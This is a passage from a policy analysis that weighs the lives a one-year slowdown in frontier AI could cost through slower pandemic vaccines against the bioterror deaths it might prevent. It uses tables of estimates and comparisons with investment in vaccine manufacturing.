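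About two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the frontier share. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of frontier share and pass-through would raise the average by about another 25%.

The increase from 12,000 to 31,000 depends on treating the middle values as medians. The 17-day figure already averages over some possibilities, such as a one-in-five chance of skipping a round of dose-finding. If 17 days is the true average, the expected loss is about 17,000 lives. The expected loss is therefore probably in the tens of thousands, even though the most plausible set of inputs gives 12,000.

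### Subtracting the added risk

The middle estimate of the danger from more capable frontier AI is 20,000 pandemic deaths a year. If a slowdown postpones all of this danger by a year, it prevents 20,000 deaths and causes 12,000 through weaker defenses, for a net saving of 8,000 lives. Fairly small changes to these estimates would reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Deaths from weaker defenses | Deaths prevented by postponing danger | Net effect of a one-year slowdown |
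|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 12,000 | 20,000 | Saves 8,000 |
| Righetti's central estimate of added risk | 12,000 | 12,000 | About zero |
| The danger is postponed by only six months | 12,000 | 10,000 | Costs 2,000 |
| Safeguards work well | 12,000 | 2,500 | Costs 9,500 |
| Full pause that delays AI by 15 months | 32,000 | 25,000 | Costs 7,000 |
| AI saves 83 days and safeguards work well | 60,000 | 2,500 | Costs 57,500 |
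| AI saves 83 days and adds far more danger | 60,000 | 200,000 | Saves 140,000 |

In Righetti's scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates to 12,000 more expected deaths. The middle estimate of the lives lost through weaker defenses is also 12,000. But Righetti's figure is a central value, and the average over his range is higher.

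This subtraction should leave out forecasts of danger from AI capabilities that already exist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast implies 30,000 added deaths a year if an AI matches a top team of virologists. A model released in 2025 already does, so a slowdown would not postpone those deaths.

With an added risk of 20,000 deaths a year and a pass-through of 0.38, the slowdown costs lives on net only if frontier AI saves more than about 28 days. The middle estimate is 17 days, so the slowdown would save lives on net. Including better and more reliable vaccines raises the estimate to 33 days, and the slowdown would then cost about 4,000 lives on net.

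The last two rows of the table show why the benefit and the danger need to be estimated together. An AI that could plan experiments and run laboratories well enough to deliver vaccines 83 days sooner might also be much more useful to an attacker. Assuming that AI transforms vaccine development but adds almost no danger is inconsistent, unless there is a specific reason to think safeguards would hold. Assuming great danger and almost no benefit also needs a reason, such as evidence that trials and factories would slow defenders more than a lack of materials would slow attackers.

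If the added risk is also lognormal, with a 90% range proportionally as wide as that from 2,500 to 200,000 deaths, its average rises to about 49,000 deaths a year. The average loss from weaker defenses is 31,000, so the slowdown would save about 18,000 lives on average. But the ranges are so wide that, if the two quantities are independent, the chance that the slowdown saves any lives on balance is only about 60%.

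### How large is the cost?

| Quantity | Lives per year |
|---|---|
| All deaths in the world, from any cause | 60 million |
| Expected pandemic deaths | 1 million |
| Gain from better manufacturing and health systems | 220,000 |
| Gain from more capable frontier AI, once it has arrived | 32,000 |
| Cost of a one-year slowdown, before subtracting added risk | 12,000 |

The all-cause figure for a year's delay, 60 million lives, is about 5,000 times the middle estimate for pandemics. Most of that difference arises because pandemics cause a small share of all deaths, whatever AI can do about them. Fan and colleagues put expected deaths from pandemic influenza at 1.2% of all deaths in 2015, and even an AI that ended every pandemic would prevent less than 2% of the 60 million. The rest arises because the pandemic estimate includes only the deaths that faster vaccines would prevent, only the part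 of that gain that needs better frontier models, and only the months by which a slowdown delays it. Even the high case, 510,000 lives, is less than 1% of the all-cause figure.

Better manufacturing and health systems would save about seven times as many lives as frontier AI. In the model by Barnsley and colleagues, these improvements prevent about 3.2 million more deaths than a 100-day vaccine alone if governments reopen gradually, or 22% of the 14.6 million deaths. Applying that 22% to the middle estimate of expected deaths gives about 220,000 lives saved in an average year.

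A separate estimate for factories alone supports this conclusion. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that their program of standby vaccine factories, able to make 24 billion extra doses a year, would cost $4,000 for each year of life saved. At the equivalent of $7.4 billion a year, that implies about 1.85 million years of life saved annually. If each person saved would otherwise have lost 20 years, an assumption their chapter doesn't make, the factories would save about 90,000 lives a year. That is nearly three times the gain from frontier AI, even though their calculation starts from far fewer expected deaths than the 1 million used here.

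Counting deaths leaves out people who fall seriously ill and recover. In the model by Barnsley and colleagues, earlier vaccines prevent about 3.2 hospital admissions for every death they prevent. At that ratio, a slowdown that caused 12,000 extra deaths would also cause about 39,000 extra hospital admissions.

A government that slowed AI could make up for the weaker defenses in other ways. If better manufacturing and health systems would save 220,000 people a year, putting them in place about three weeks sooner would offset the middle estimate of deaths from a one-year slowdown.
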